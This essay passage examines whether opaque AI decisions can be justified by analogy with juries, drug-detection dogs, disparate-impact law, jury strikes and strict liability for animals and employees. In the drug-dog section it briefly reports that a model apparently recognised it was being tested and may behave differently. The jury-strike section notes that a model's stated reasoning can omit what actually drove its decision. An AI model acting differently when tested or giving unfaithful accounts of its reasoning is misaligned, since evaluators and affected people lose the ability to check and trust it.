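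However, a judge and jury can agree and both be wrong. If a witness lies convincingly, for example, both may believe her. Some agreement also happens by chance. Spencer (2006), in *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts*, calculates that judges and juries would have agreed 62 per cent of the time in both studies even if their verdicts had been unrelated, because both convict most defendants.

Spencer found a way to estimate accuracy without assuming that the judge is right. Suppose that the judge and the jury each reach the correct verdict with probability *p*, and that their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is *p*² + (1 − *p*)². Without the deadlocked juries, the agreement rate in the newer data is 77 per cent, which makes *p* about 87 per cent. The 1950s data give 89 per cent. (The equation also has a second solution, 13 per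 cent for the newer data, because two deciders who are nearly always wrong agree just as often. Spencer takes the higher one.)

The true figure for juries is probably lower than 87 per cent. Judges and juries hear the same misleading evidence, so they tend to make the same mistakes, which raises their agreement but not their accuracy. Judges may also be more accurate than juries. If the gap were ten percentage points, the estimate for juries would fall to 82 per cent.

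A more detailed model, which also uses the ratings of the strength of the evidence, estimates that juries convicted 25 per cent of the defendants who were not guilty and acquitted 14 per cent of those who were. Because most defendants were guilty, this comes to about seven wrongful convictions and ten wrongful acquittals in every 100 trials. About one convicted defendant in ten was not guilty. Judges would have been slightly more accurate overall, but they would have convicted about 37 per cent of the defendants who were not guilty.

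These estimates are rough. They come from 290 trials that were not a random sample, and Spencer warns against applying them to other courts. The model also cannot cleanly separate innocent defendants from those whose guilt the prosecution failed to prove. Still, it is hard to conclude from these figures that wrongful convictions are very rare.

Jury errors also affect some defendants more than others. *The Impact of Jury Race in Criminal Trials* (Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson, 2010) studied trials in Florida, where the pool of people called for jury service changes from day to day largely by chance. When the pool was all white, juries convicted black defendants 16 percentage points more often than white defendants. When it included at least one black person, the gap disappeared. Defendants in similar cases therefore faced different chances of conviction depending on who had been called that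 day.

The law accepted juries for centuries before anyone tried to measure their reliability, so measured reliability is probably not why it accepts them. People may value juries for other reasons, for instance because they put ordinary citizens between the state and the accused. The safeguards may still be the best justification for relying on juries, but the jury's record is a poor standard for AI. A developer whose model gets one case in eight wrong shouldn't be able to defend it by saying that juries may do no better.

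### Independent errors and shared errors

Some of the jury's safeguards have counterparts for AI. A developer can withhold a fact from a model more completely than a judge can make jurors forget it, although the model may still infer it from other data, such as ethnicity from a postcode. A deployer can require several models to agree, much as some courts require a unanimous jury. A reviewer can check whether the evidence on file supports the decision, as an appeal court does with a conviction.

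The independence of juries is harder to copy with AI. A court chooses jurors largely at random and dismisses them after one case, whereas one model may be used to decide millions of cases and repeat the same mistake in all of them.

Suppose that in each of two countries, 1,000 people each apply to three banks for a loan they ought to get. In the first country, the banks employ 1,000 loan officers, who each wrongly refuse 5 per cent of applicants, independently of one another. In the second, every bank uses the same model, which wrongly refuses the same 5 per cent of people every time. The banks in each country make 3,000 decisions and get about 150 of them wrong.

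The loan officers wrongly refuse about 143 people at least once. But the chance that all three banks wrongly refuse a given person is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or one in 8,000, so everyone can probably get a loan somewhere. With the shared model, all three banks wrongly refuse the same 50 people and make no errors about the other 950.

A shared model's errors are also harder for applicants to notice than those of separate loan officers, but they may be easier to correct once someone looks for them. An applicant who gets a refusal from one loan officer and an offer from another can tell that one of them may have been wrong. If the shared model refuses her three times, she may conclude that she deserved it. But the model's errors are more likely to have a common cause, like the software that read any income typed with a comma as zero. An auditor who finds that cause can correct the decision for everyone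 it affected, whereas 1,000 loan officers may be making 1,000 different mistakes.

*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) proposes measuring this concentration by dividing the share of people who fail everywhere by the share expected if the failures were independent. In the example, that is 5 per cent divided by 0.0125 per cent, or 400.

More than 60 per cent of the Fortune 100, a list of the largest American companies, use the same service to screen résumés, according to *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023). Employers that use different models may still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time expected by chance. More accurate models shared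 more errors, even when they came from different companies, so this overlap may grow as models improve.

Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring with real résumés. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants as ranked by a language model. If 20 firms had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 per cent would have received no interviews. When each firm picked one of the available models at random, about 20 per cent received none. This suggests that a panel of 12 language models would be much less independent than its size implies, although the 20 per cent is not an error rate, because some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable for the job.

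Some researchers think the concern about shared algorithms is exaggerated. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that if 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will miss out however many algorithms the employers use. They also argue that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when all outcomes depend on one ranking. They are more sympathetic to the objection that a single algorithm wastes information, because different algorithms can correct one another's mistakes. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that sharing an algorithm can make decisions worse overall even when that algorithm is the more accurate choice for each employer.

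The point about a fixed number of jobs seems right for a single round of hiring, but over a career the same ten people may miss out every time. The point also applies less well to loans, since a bank can often lend to everyone who meets its standard. Hedden and Raghavan accept that when the standard is fixed, more people succeed somewhere if the algorithms differ.

Independence also helps an individual defendant less than it helps a borrower, because a defendant usually has one trial and cannot take her case to another jury if the first gets it wrong. Independence mainly protects the public, by preventing one group of twelve from imposing its prejudices on every defendant. This protection is partial, as the results from all-white jury pools show.

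### Rerunning a decision, and the standing to condemn

One clear advantage of AI over juries is that people can rerun a model with different inputs. Nobody could repeat Peña-Rodriguez's trial with a white defendant to see whether the same jurors would acquit. But a bank can resubmit a refused mortgage application with only the applicant's nationality changed. If the model then approves it, the bank has strong evidence of discrimination, even without understanding how the model works.

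The test has limits. A model may infer nationality from the applicant's name or previous addresses, so the tester has to change those too. Some models give different answers to the same input, so the tester has to run each version of the application many times. The bank must also have kept the original application and the version of the model that it used. These problems have practical solutions, but English and American law forbids most of the equivalent inquiries into a jury's reasoning.

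A different objection is that only people can properly condemn someone. Chakravarti argues in *AI is showing up in court cases* that jurors have to live with the possibility of punishing an innocent person, and that they imagine themselves in the defendant's place. She draws on the legal historian James Whitman, who traces the idea of reasonable doubt to medieval Christians' fear of passing a judgment that belonged to God. On this view, a conviction carries moral weight partly because members of the community have accepted responsibility for it. An AI system cannot take that responsibility, even if it can report how uncertain it is.

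This seems a good reason to keep AI from deciding guilt, but it has little to do with opacity, because explaining its reasoning would not give a machine any more standing to condemn someone. The objection also doesn't apply to most of the decisions for which companies use AI. A bank that refuses a mortgage, for example, isn't condemning the applicant, and no one expects it to get a jury's approval.

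### The double-standard debate

Philosophers have had a similar debate about human decision-makers in general. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that many proposals hold AI to a standard that people cannot meet. In 2018, for example, a House of Lords committee said it was unacceptable to use AI for decisions that substantially affect someone's life unless the system could give "a full and satisfactory explanation". Judges do not meet this standard. Their stated reasons may hide their real ones, and appeal courts are reluctant to question a trial judge's view of whether a witness was telling the truth.

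Zerilli and colleagues think AI should give the kind of explanation that people normally give one another, in terms of beliefs, aims and the factors that mattered most. If Mary stays at home on Saturday because she is saving for a house, that explains her choice without any account of her neurons. Similarly, an insurer could tell a driver that she would have qualified for its cheapest rate if she had done no more than 10 per cent of her driving at night. This position is less radical than the argument from juries, because it would require AI to give roughly the explanation that a judge gives, whereas a jury gives none.

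They also consider the objection that an algorithm may affect millions of people. They reply that a supreme court's rulings bind a whole country, and that decisions with higher stakes call for more transparency whether a person or a machine makes them. This is a fair reply to anyone who wants stricter rules for machines just because they are machines, but it weakens the comparison with juries. Supreme courts usually publish reasons for their rulings, while a jury's verdict decides one case and sets no precedent. A widely used model is more like a supreme court in this respect, because it applies the same learned patterns to every later case.

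Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a double standard. Their example is Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max that crashed, killing 189 people. Its automated stability system relied on a single sensor, and when that sensor malfunctioned, the system pushed the nose down. Engineers needed to know that the design depended on one sensor. Saying that the system "believed" the plane was climbing too steeply would not have told them what to fix. Günther and Kasirzadeh add that people choose how to build algorithms, and so bear more responsibility for an algorithm's flaws than for those of another person's brain.

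The example shows that investigators need access to a system's design after an accident, but not that every decision needs an explanation. Engineers could also read the stability system's rules, so it was not opaque in the way a neural network is. Their other argument is more relevant to opaque AI. Some neural networks rely on combinations of inputs that match no human concept, so a description in terms of beliefs and reasons may be false or meaningless. It is unclear how often this happens, because researchers still disagree about how much of a network people can interpret.

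In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill accepts for the sake of argument that AI is as transparent as people are, but objects that the two are opaque in different ways. Human minds evolved slowly and work in broadly similar ways, so people know roughly what kinds of mistakes to expect from them. AI systems change quickly and may fail in ways no person would. Hill mentions the fear that a powerful AI would pursue a badly chosen goal until it destroyed humanity, and the more ordinary concern that AI will find new ways to discriminate and to hide it.

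Hill probably exaggerates how varied AI systems are, given how many errors language models share. But his objection is the most serious problem for the premise about equivalent safeguards. Courts designed the jury's safeguards around familiar human weaknesses. Mirza's judge could warn the jurors about the interpreter because he could guess what some of them might think. No judge would think to warn a jury against reading £40,000 as zero because of the comma. Copying the jury's safeguards would therefore leave gaps, and a deployer has to look for the failures its own system is prone to.

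The argument from juries shows that a missing explanation is not always a sufficient objection to opaque AI. But deployers cannot rely on the argument if they have not built safeguards, and it leaves open whether suitable safeguards exist for a particular use. Zerilli and colleagues accept that stricter rules for AI would probably be justified if AI became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people, since regulators could then reasonably demand the better performance.

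### What members of the public chose

Members of the public do not seem to want one rule for every use of AI. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes two citizens' juries held in February 2019, one in Manchester and one in Coventry. A citizens' jury is a panel that hears from experts and discusses a policy question, and is unrelated to a court. Each panel had 18 people, chosen to resemble the English population, and met for five days.

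The participants compared three imaginary systems. The first explained its decisions fully but was less accurate than a human expert. The second matched the expert and gave a partial explanation. The third was more accurate than the expert and explained nothing. The 36 participants voted on which system to use in four settings:

| | Full explanation, least accurate | Partial explanation | No explanation, most accurate |
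|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donated kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice (risk of reoffending) | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the medical cases, participants thought mainly about saving lives and avoiding wasted kidneys. One compared a patient who gets a kidney to a lottery winner, who doesn't need to know the order the balls came up in. In the job and criminal justice cases, participants wanted people to learn how to improve their prospects and were more worried about biased data. They also doubted there was always one best person for a job, so accuracy mattered less to them.

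Participants most wanted an explanation from AI in criminal cases, where court juries give no reasons for their verdicts. Fifteen of the 36 preferred a system that gave full explanations, even though it performed worse than a human expert. They were considering predictions about reoffending, not verdicts, but the result suggests that people who tolerate unexplained verdicts do not automatically tolerate unexplained software.

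Thirty-six people are too few to represent a country, and the two panels sometimes disagreed. On job applications, 14 of the 18 people in Coventry chose the partial explanation, while Manchester split evenly between the three systems. The witnesses may have influenced the votes. In the medical cases, the panels heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and from someone who supported stroke survivors. In the other cases, they heard from recruiters and criminal justice experts, who would use the systems, not from job applicants or defendants. The researchers also chose the accuracy levels to create a clear trade-off, but in practice a simpler model that people can follow is sometimes just as accurate.

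## Judging unexplained decisions by their record

A jury disbands after one case, so nobody can say how often it is right. Other opaque decision-makers repeatedly make the same kind of decision, and courts can judge them by how those decisions turn out. American courts do this with drug-detection dogs, employers' hiring tests and, less successfully, lawyers who reject potential jurors.

### Drug dogs and controlled tests

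In June 2006 William Wheetley, a sheriff's officer in Florida, stopped Clayton Harris's truck because its licence plate had expired. Harris was shaking, had an open can of beer and refused to let Wheetley search the truck. Wheetley then walked his drug-detection dog, Aldo, around it. Aldo alerted at the driver's door handle, meaning he signalled that he smelled drugs there. Wheetley searched the truck and found none of the drugs Aldo had learned to detect, but found 200 pseudoephedrine pills, 8,000 matches and other ingredients for making methamphetamine. While Harris was on bail, Wheetley stopped him again, Aldo alerted again, and this time Wheetley found nothing of interest.

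Wheetley needed probable cause for the search, which means a fair probability of finding contraband or evidence of a crime. Nobody can ask a dog what it smelled, so Florida's Supreme Court required police to produce the dog's field records, including how often it had alerted when there were no drugs. Wheetley had kept records only of alerts that led to arrests. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected this requirement. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that a court can presume a dog's alert provides probable cause if a genuine organisation has certified the dog after testing it in a controlled setting, or if the dog has recently passed a training programme that tested it.

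Kagan thought a dog's record in the field could mislead in both directions. When a dog misses drugs in a car, the officer usually lets the car go and never learns of the mistake. When a dog alerts and the officer finds nothing, the dog may have smelled well-hidden drugs or a trace of earlier ones. Harris used methamphetamine regularly, so he had probably left the smell on the door handle. A controlled test avoids both problems because the organisers know where the drugs are. The defendant can still argue that the test was too lax, or that the officer prompted the dog.

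This seems a reasonable way to decide whether to trust an opaque decider, but only if the tests are good. UNC School of Government's *Alert by a Trained or Certified Drug Dog Normally Provides Probable Cause* warns that drug-dog training appears to be unregulated, so programmes may vary greatly. Kagan answered that police have strong incentives to use accurate dogs, because false alerts waste their time. That incentive is probably weaker when an officer already suspects a driver and wants a legal ground for a search. Aldo's training logs showed that he always found the hidden drugs and that his work was rated satisfactory, but the Court did not say how often he alerted when there were no drugs to find.

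That figure matters a great deal. Suppose 1 car in 100 carries drugs, and a dog alerts to 95 per cent of the cars with drugs and 5 per cent of those without. Out of 10,000 cars, 100 carry drugs, and the dog alerts to 95 of them. It also alerts to 495 of the other 9,900. Only 95 of its 590 alerts, or about 16 per cent, are right.

If *b* is the share of cars with drugs, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alert rate, the share of alerts that are correct is *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*). If officers use the same dog only on suspicious cars, of which one in five carries drugs, about 83 per cent of its alerts are correct. The same arithmetic applies to software that flags benefit claims for fraud. Knowing that a developer's model catches 95 per cent of fraudulent claims is not enough to work out how many of the people it flags are honest.

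A controlled test can also go wrong if the handler thinks he knows the answer. Lisa Lit, Julie Schweitzer and Anita Oberbauer tested this in *Handler Beliefs Affect Scent Detection Dog Outcomes* (2011). Eighteen teams of dogs and handlers each made eight short searches, with no drugs or explosives to find in any of them. In half the searches, the researchers falsely told the handlers that a piece of paper marked the location of a scent. In some searches they also hid food and toys to attract the dogs.

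All 225 alerts in 144 searches were therefore mistakes. When there was a paper marker, handlers reported more alerts at the marked spot than elsewhere. The markers affected the location of alerts more than the food and toys did. The researchers had deliberately misled the handlers, so dogs in ordinary use may make fewer mistakes. It is unclear whether the handlers prompted the dogs or reported alerts that the dogs had not given. *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior* treats both as risks of detection work.

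One remedy is blind testing, in which the handler does not know where the drugs are. Harris's lawyers questioned whether Aldo's training had included enough blind testing, but they did not raise this until the Supreme Court, which was too late.

Tests also need to resemble the conditions of use. In *You Are Not My Handler!*, nine dogs detected fewer targets with a second handler than with their first, and three did not work for the second handler at all. *Canine Olfaction* describes an experiment with dogs trained to detect potassium chlorate, an ingredient of some explosives. When tested on four mixtures of it with other substances, 87 per cent of the dogs missed at least one.

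Similarly, an AI model's test results apply only to the version, settings and kind of input that the developer tested. A deployer who changes any of these needs new tests. Unlike a dog, a model may also recognise that it is being tested, as Claude apparently did in Anthropic's experiments, and behave differently.

### Disparate impact

Duke Power, an electricity company, once barred black employees at its plant in Draper, North Carolina, from every job except labouring. It later required a high-school diploma or a pass in standardised tests for the better jobs. According to the Supreme Court's opinion on Justia, both requirements disqualified black applicants at a much higher rate than white ones. Yet white employees who met neither requirement, having got those jobs before the requirements existed, continued to do them well.

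In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), lower courts had found no intention to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held that this did not excuse the company. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against job discrimination, bars employers from relying on tests "unless they are demonstrably a reasonable measure of job performance" (quoted in Constitutional Law Reporter 2017). Unlawful discrimination that claimants can show from a practice's unequal results, without proof of intent, is called disparate impact.

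Congress wrote the procedure into the statute in 1991, and the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets it out. The burden of proof moves back and forth between the two sides:

1. The applicant must show that a particular employment practice causes unequal results by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
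3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative that would reduce the inequality.

The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, federal guidelines from 1978, provide a rule of thumb for spotting unequal results. The employer divides each group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate, and a ratio below four-fifths generally counts as evidence of disparate impact. Suppose an AI model selects 60 of 100 white applicants and 40 of 100 black applicants. The ratio is 40 per cent divided by 60 per cent, or 0.67, so the model fails the four-fifths rule, and would have had to select at least 48 black applicants to pass.

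The ratio is unreliable when numbers are small. If an employer has ten white and ten black applicants and picks ten names from a hat, the split will be six to four or more uneven about two times in three. With 100 applicants in each group and 100 names drawn, a split at least that uneven will occur less than once in 100 attempts. Courts therefore also consider whether chance could plausibly explain the difference.

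Opacity need not prevent an applicant from making a claim. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the Supreme Court required claimants to identify the specific practice that caused the inequality. This requirement could have been a serious obstacle to challenging a neural network, since nobody may be able to say which of its inputs was responsible. But the Civil Rights Act of 1991 lets claimants treat a decision-making process as a single practice if they show that its elements cannot be analyzed separately. An applicant could probably challenge the whole model on this basis.

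The employer's defence is a justification for using the model. A common way to support it is to compare employees' scores with their later performance. If people who scored above 70 make half as many serious errors as those who scored below 70, the employer has some evidence that the scores are related to the job. It does not have to explain why the model gave a particular applicant 62.

This makes disparate impact well suited to opaque AI, but the performance data have the same flaw as the dog's record on the road. An employer sees how well the people it hired perform, but never learns whether the people it rejected would have done better. A fair comparison also requires a fair measure of performance. If supervisors give black employees unfairly low ratings, a model that predicts those ratings will look accurate.

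### Workday and the federal retreat

The best-known American test of these rules against AI is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, who is black, over 40 and disabled, sued the software company Workday in 2023, claiming its algorithm discriminated against him on all three grounds (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed other applicants to join the age claim. In June 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss discrimination claims against the company (Sellers, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, 2026).

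More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The claimants also want to represent nationwide groups of applicants in claims about race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to reject that request and to break up the existing group. She will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

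Workday says it made none of the hiring decisions, and that there is no evidence its AI features scored or screened most of the 15,000. It also says the claimants' expert did not analyse age, because the data they obtained from the litigation do not include it. If so, nobody can use those data to compare the selection rates of older and younger applicants.

Workday also argues that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and the nearly 500 that had not. This comparison is less informative than it sounds, because most job applications end in rejection or silence anyway. A better test is whether the rates of these outcomes differed between groups of applicants, and whether the gap was larger where employers used the features.

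The federal government has largely stopped bringing disparate-impact cases. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281 against this kind of liability. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the order led the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII, to drop the theory. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, declared the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines unconstitutional.

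The Office of Legal Counsel's main argument is that employers who fear liability for unequal results will make decisions based on race to avoid it. It points to *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the city of New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters did better than others. The Supreme Court held that discarding the results was itself unlawful discrimination. The Office thinks courts should presume that selection methods are related to the job, and hold employers liable only for irrational or arbitrary practices.

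The concern about incentives is fair, since an employer can satisfy the four-fifths rule by choosing people by race. But the proposed standard would make disparate impact much less useful for opaque AI. Instead of explaining a model, an employer offers evidence that it predicts performance. If courts presume that the model is related to the job, the employer may not have to provide either the explanation or the evidence.

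A group of former EEOC leaders made a related objection in July 2026, calling disparate impact "one of the few legal guardrails" for automated hiring. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarises their objection and notes that the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion does not bind federal courts.

The statute has not changed. Private applicants can still sue, as National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) emphasises, and states can enforce their own laws. But the evidence may become harder to get. The EEOC has sent a plan to withdraw the 1978 guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. A separate proposal would end the duty to keep records that let people analyse selection methods by race, sex and ethnicity.

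Hsu (2026) reported on 8 December, in *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*, that the EEOC had voted two to one to stop collecting demographic data from employers. The data cover employees, not applicants, so they could not be used to calculate a particular model's selection rates, but the EEOC had used them for six decades to look for signs of discrimination.

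### Jury strikes and invented reasons

American lawyers can reject, or "strike", some potential jurors without giving a reason. At the burglary trial of James Batson, who was black, the prosecutor used his strikes to remove all four black people from the jury pool. In *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986), the Supreme Court held that a defendant can object if the pattern of strikes, or other evidence, suggests discrimination. The prosecutor must then give a reason unrelated to race, and the judge decides whether the strike was discriminatory.

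This could be an attractive model for AI because a company would have to answer for a suspicious pattern without having to explain every decision. But reasons are easy to invent. Justice Thurgood Marshall predicted this problem in *Batson* and argued for abolishing peremptory strikes.

In *Purkett v. Elem* (1995), a prosecutor said he had struck one black man from the jury because of his long, unkempt hair, moustache and beard. The Supreme Court held that a prosecutor's stated reason need not be "persuasive, or even plausible" to count as an answer to a claim of discrimination. The judge can still disbelieve the reason, but that usually means concluding that a lawyer who regularly appears in her court has lied to her or deceived himself.

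Some of the most successful challenges have relied on records that contradicted the stated reasons. In *Foster v. Chatman* (2016), the defence obtained the prosecution's notes almost 20 years after the trial and found that someone had highlighted the names of black potential jurors in green. In *Flowers v. Mississippi* (2019), the state tried the same man six times and struck 41 of the 42 black potential jurors it could have struck. At the sixth trial, the prosecution asked the five black people it struck a total of 145 questions, and the 11 white people who joined the jury a total of 12.

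Some states now rely less on the lawyer's honesty. Since 2018, judges in Washington State have had to refuse a peremptory strike if an objective observer could view race as a factor, whatever the lawyer intended. They must also presume that some common reasons for a strike, such as the juror's distrust of the police, are invalid. Arizona abolished peremptory strikes in 2022.

AI makes it much easier to invent reasons. An employer can ask a language model to justify any rejection and get a fluent, lawful-sounding answer in seconds. The answer may also be false even if nobody lied, because a model's written reasoning can omit what affected its decision. A judge who doubts a prosecutor's explanation can question him and consider whether he seems honest, but a model's fluency is little evidence that its account is true.

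A generated reason should therefore not settle a complaint about a suspicious pattern, but people can test it. In jury cases, courts test a prosecutor's reason for removing a juror by checking whether he kept white jurors to whom it applied equally. An auditor can likewise check whether the model accepted other job applicants with the same stated problem, or rerun a rejected application with that problem removed. If the model still rejects the applicant, the stated reason cannot be the whole explanation.

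### Rare disasters and individual wrongs

A good record is weak evidence about the risk of disasters too rare to have appeared in it. Suppose a system has completed *n* independent operations without a disaster, and each has the same probability *p* of causing one. The chance of such a record is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 1,000 clean operations, a disaster rate as high as 3 in 1,000 is therefore still plausible. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below one in a million, a developer would need about three million clean operations.

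Even that calculation is optimistic, because it assumes future operations will resemble past ones. A new version of the model may behave differently, and copies of one model can share an error that appears only in unusual conditions. Someone may also misuse the system in a way no earlier user tried.

Records are also poor evidence of whether a decision wronged a particular person. In the hiring example, the model would have selected 20 more black applicants at the rate it selected white applicants. But nobody can tell from the figures which 20 of the 60 rejected applicants would have been selected. American courts sometimes therefore divide the lost pay among everyone who might have got a job. Some people then receive money for jobs they would never have had, and others receive less than they lost.

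A fair overall result also does not mean that everyone received fair treatment. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), black state employees had failed a written exam for promotion at a much higher rate than white employees. The state then promoted about 23 per cent of the black candidates and 14 per cent of the white ones, and argued that this final result defeated the discrimination claim. The Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that the black employees who had failed could still challenge the exam, however many other black candidates the state had promoted, because Title VII protects individuals as well as groups.

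## Strict liability: paying for harm whatever the reason

A system with a good record can still fail and hurt someone. Strict liability can get that person compensation without an explanation of the failure, but English and American courts impose it only for a short list of dangers, each with its own conditions.

### Dangerous things and dangerous activities

In the 1860s John Rylands had a reservoir built on his land in Lancashire. The water burst through an abandoned mine shaft and flooded Thomas Fletcher's coal mine next door. Rylands had not been careless himself, but in *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868) the House of Lords made him pay for the damage.

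Anyone relying on that case today must show that the defendant did something he knew, or should have known, would be exceptionally dangerous if the thing on his land escaped. The escape can be very unlikely, according to a summary in Litigation Letter, but the use of the land must be unusual. *Insurance between neighbours* adds that judges have also required the harm to be foreseeable and have barred claims for personal injury under the rule.

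The leading modern decision on the *Rylands* rule is the House of Lords' *Transco Plc v Stockport Metropolitan Borough Council* (2003). A water pipe serving a council block of 66 flats leaked for a long time before anyone noticed. The water made an embankment collapse, which left a high-pressure gas main without support. The gas company, Transco, made the main safe and asked the council to pay. The council had not been negligent. The judges unanimously rejected the claim because piping water to a block of flats was too ordinary for the *Rylands* rule to apply.

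Lord Bingham noted that few if any claimants had won on this rule alone in the previous 60 years, and that Australia's highest court had merged it into negligence. He kept the rule partly because he thought there was a category of case, "however small it may be", in which it was just to make someone pay even if they were not at fault.

American courts often follow the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an unofficial statement of the law on civil wrongs. Lewis & Clark Law School's *Strict Liability*, a handout for students, reproduces section 20, which covers "abnormally dangerous" activities. An activity qualifies if it meets two conditions:

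- It creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm, even when everyone involved takes reasonable care.
- It is not in common usage.

Blasting with explosives is the standard example. The handout also describes a farmer who burns the straw on his fields. He takes every reasonable precaution, but fires like his still escape about one time in ten and do substantial damage. Burning straw probably meets the first condition, and whether it meets the second may depend on how many of his neighbours do it too.

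In *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (2018), the legal economist Steven Shavell argues that courts should drop the second condition, that the activity be uncommon. American judges have classed operating a dam, transporting hazardous substances and displaying fireworks as common activities, so victims usually have to prove negligence. Even a single company's gas network can count as common if its pipes run throughout a town. Shavell found no other country with this condition, and he points out that an activity is no less dangerous because many people do it. Under the American rule, a dangerous new technology could escape strict liability once it became widely used.

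French courts apply strict liability much more broadly than English or American ones, holding people liable for harm caused by almost any object under their control, including a board with a nail sticking out of it. The leading French case, from 1930, concerned an ordinary delivery truck that hit a girl. Germany's civil code imposes strict liability only for certain animals, and the legislature has to add anything else by statute.

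In most of these systems the claimant still has to prove what caused the harm. In an American case reproduced by Open Casebook, the Dyers persuaded Maine's highest court to adopt strict liability for blasting. But the blasting company disputed that its explosions had damaged their property, so the court sent the case back for a decision on that point. Under Serbian law, the owner of a dangerous thing has to disprove causation instead, according to Cvetković (2025) in *Black Box as a Justification for Strict Liability for AI-Related Damage*.

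### Animals

Animals are probably the closest precedent for an opaque machine that acts on its own. They respond to their surroundings in ways their owners can't fully predict, and they can't tell a court what prompted them.

Under the Restatement, the owner of a wild animal is strictly liable for the physical harm it causes. An animal counts as wild if it belongs to a category that people have not generally domesticated and that is likely to injure someone unless restrained. Because the test applies to the category, the owner of a tame bear is liable even if the bear has been gentle for years.

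A dog's owner is strictly liable only if he knew, or had reason to know, that the dog had a dangerous tendency abnormal for dogs, and if that tendency caused the harm. If a dog with a history of biting trips someone instead, that person has to prove the owner was negligent.

The claimant does not have to explain the animal's behaviour in either case. If a dog that has bitten two people bites a postman, the court needs evidence of the earlier bites and of this one. It does not matter whether the dog was frightened, hungry or in pain. The dog's history partly takes the place of an explanation that might be needed elsewhere, much as certification does for a drug-detection dog.

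Strict liability makes the keeper of a wild animal pay only for harm that results from what makes the animal dangerous. Simons (2009), in *The Restatement (Third) of Torts and Traditional Strict Liability*, quotes an example from the previous edition of the Restatement. If a tame bear mauls someone, its keeper pays, whatever precautions he took. But if the bear escapes and falls asleep on a dark road, and a careful driver runs into it, the driver has to prove that the keeper was negligent, because the bear caused harm only as an obstacle.

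People who approach an animal for their own benefit also lose the protection of strict liability. If a tiger escapes from a zoo and injures someone who lives nearby, that person can claim without proving fault. But an injured visitor to the zoo has to prove negligence, and so does a vet bitten by a dog she agreed to treat.

The rule for dogs would leave a large gap if courts applied it to AI. A company would be strictly liable if it kept using a model after learning that the model sometimes wrecked customers' machinery. But the first victim of an unfamiliar failure would have to prove negligence, and AI systems may well fail in ways nobody has seen before. About half of American jurisdictions have closed this gap for dogs by making owners strictly liable for bites even when the dog had shown no sign of being dangerous.

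### Employees

Employers also pay for harm without having been careless themselves, under a rule called vicarious liability. A delivery company may have chosen its driver well, trained him and maintained his van, but it will usually have to pay if he drives through a red light and hits a cyclist.

Lord Burrows explains in the UK Supreme Court's *Trustees of the Barry Congregation of Jehovah's Witnesses v BXB* (2023) that vicarious liability differs from other forms of strict liability because the defendant is liable for a tort (a civil wrong) that someone else committed. The court asks whether the relationship between the defendant and the wrongdoer was employment or something like it, and then whether the tort was closely enough connected with that relationship.

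The cyclist therefore has to prove that the driver was at fault, usually by comparing his driving with that of a careful driver. She does not have to prove that he was tired or distracted. In this respect the court treats him as opaque, because it can decide whether his conduct was justified without establishing what he was thinking.

Motives can still matter when a court decides whether the wrong was connected with the job. In *BXB*, an elder of a Jehovah's Witness congregation raped a friend from the same congregation. The trial judge held the congregation liable, partly because the elder believed he needed to commit adultery to have religious grounds for divorce. The Court of Appeal upheld this, but the Supreme Court reversed the decision because the elder had not been carrying out his role at the time.

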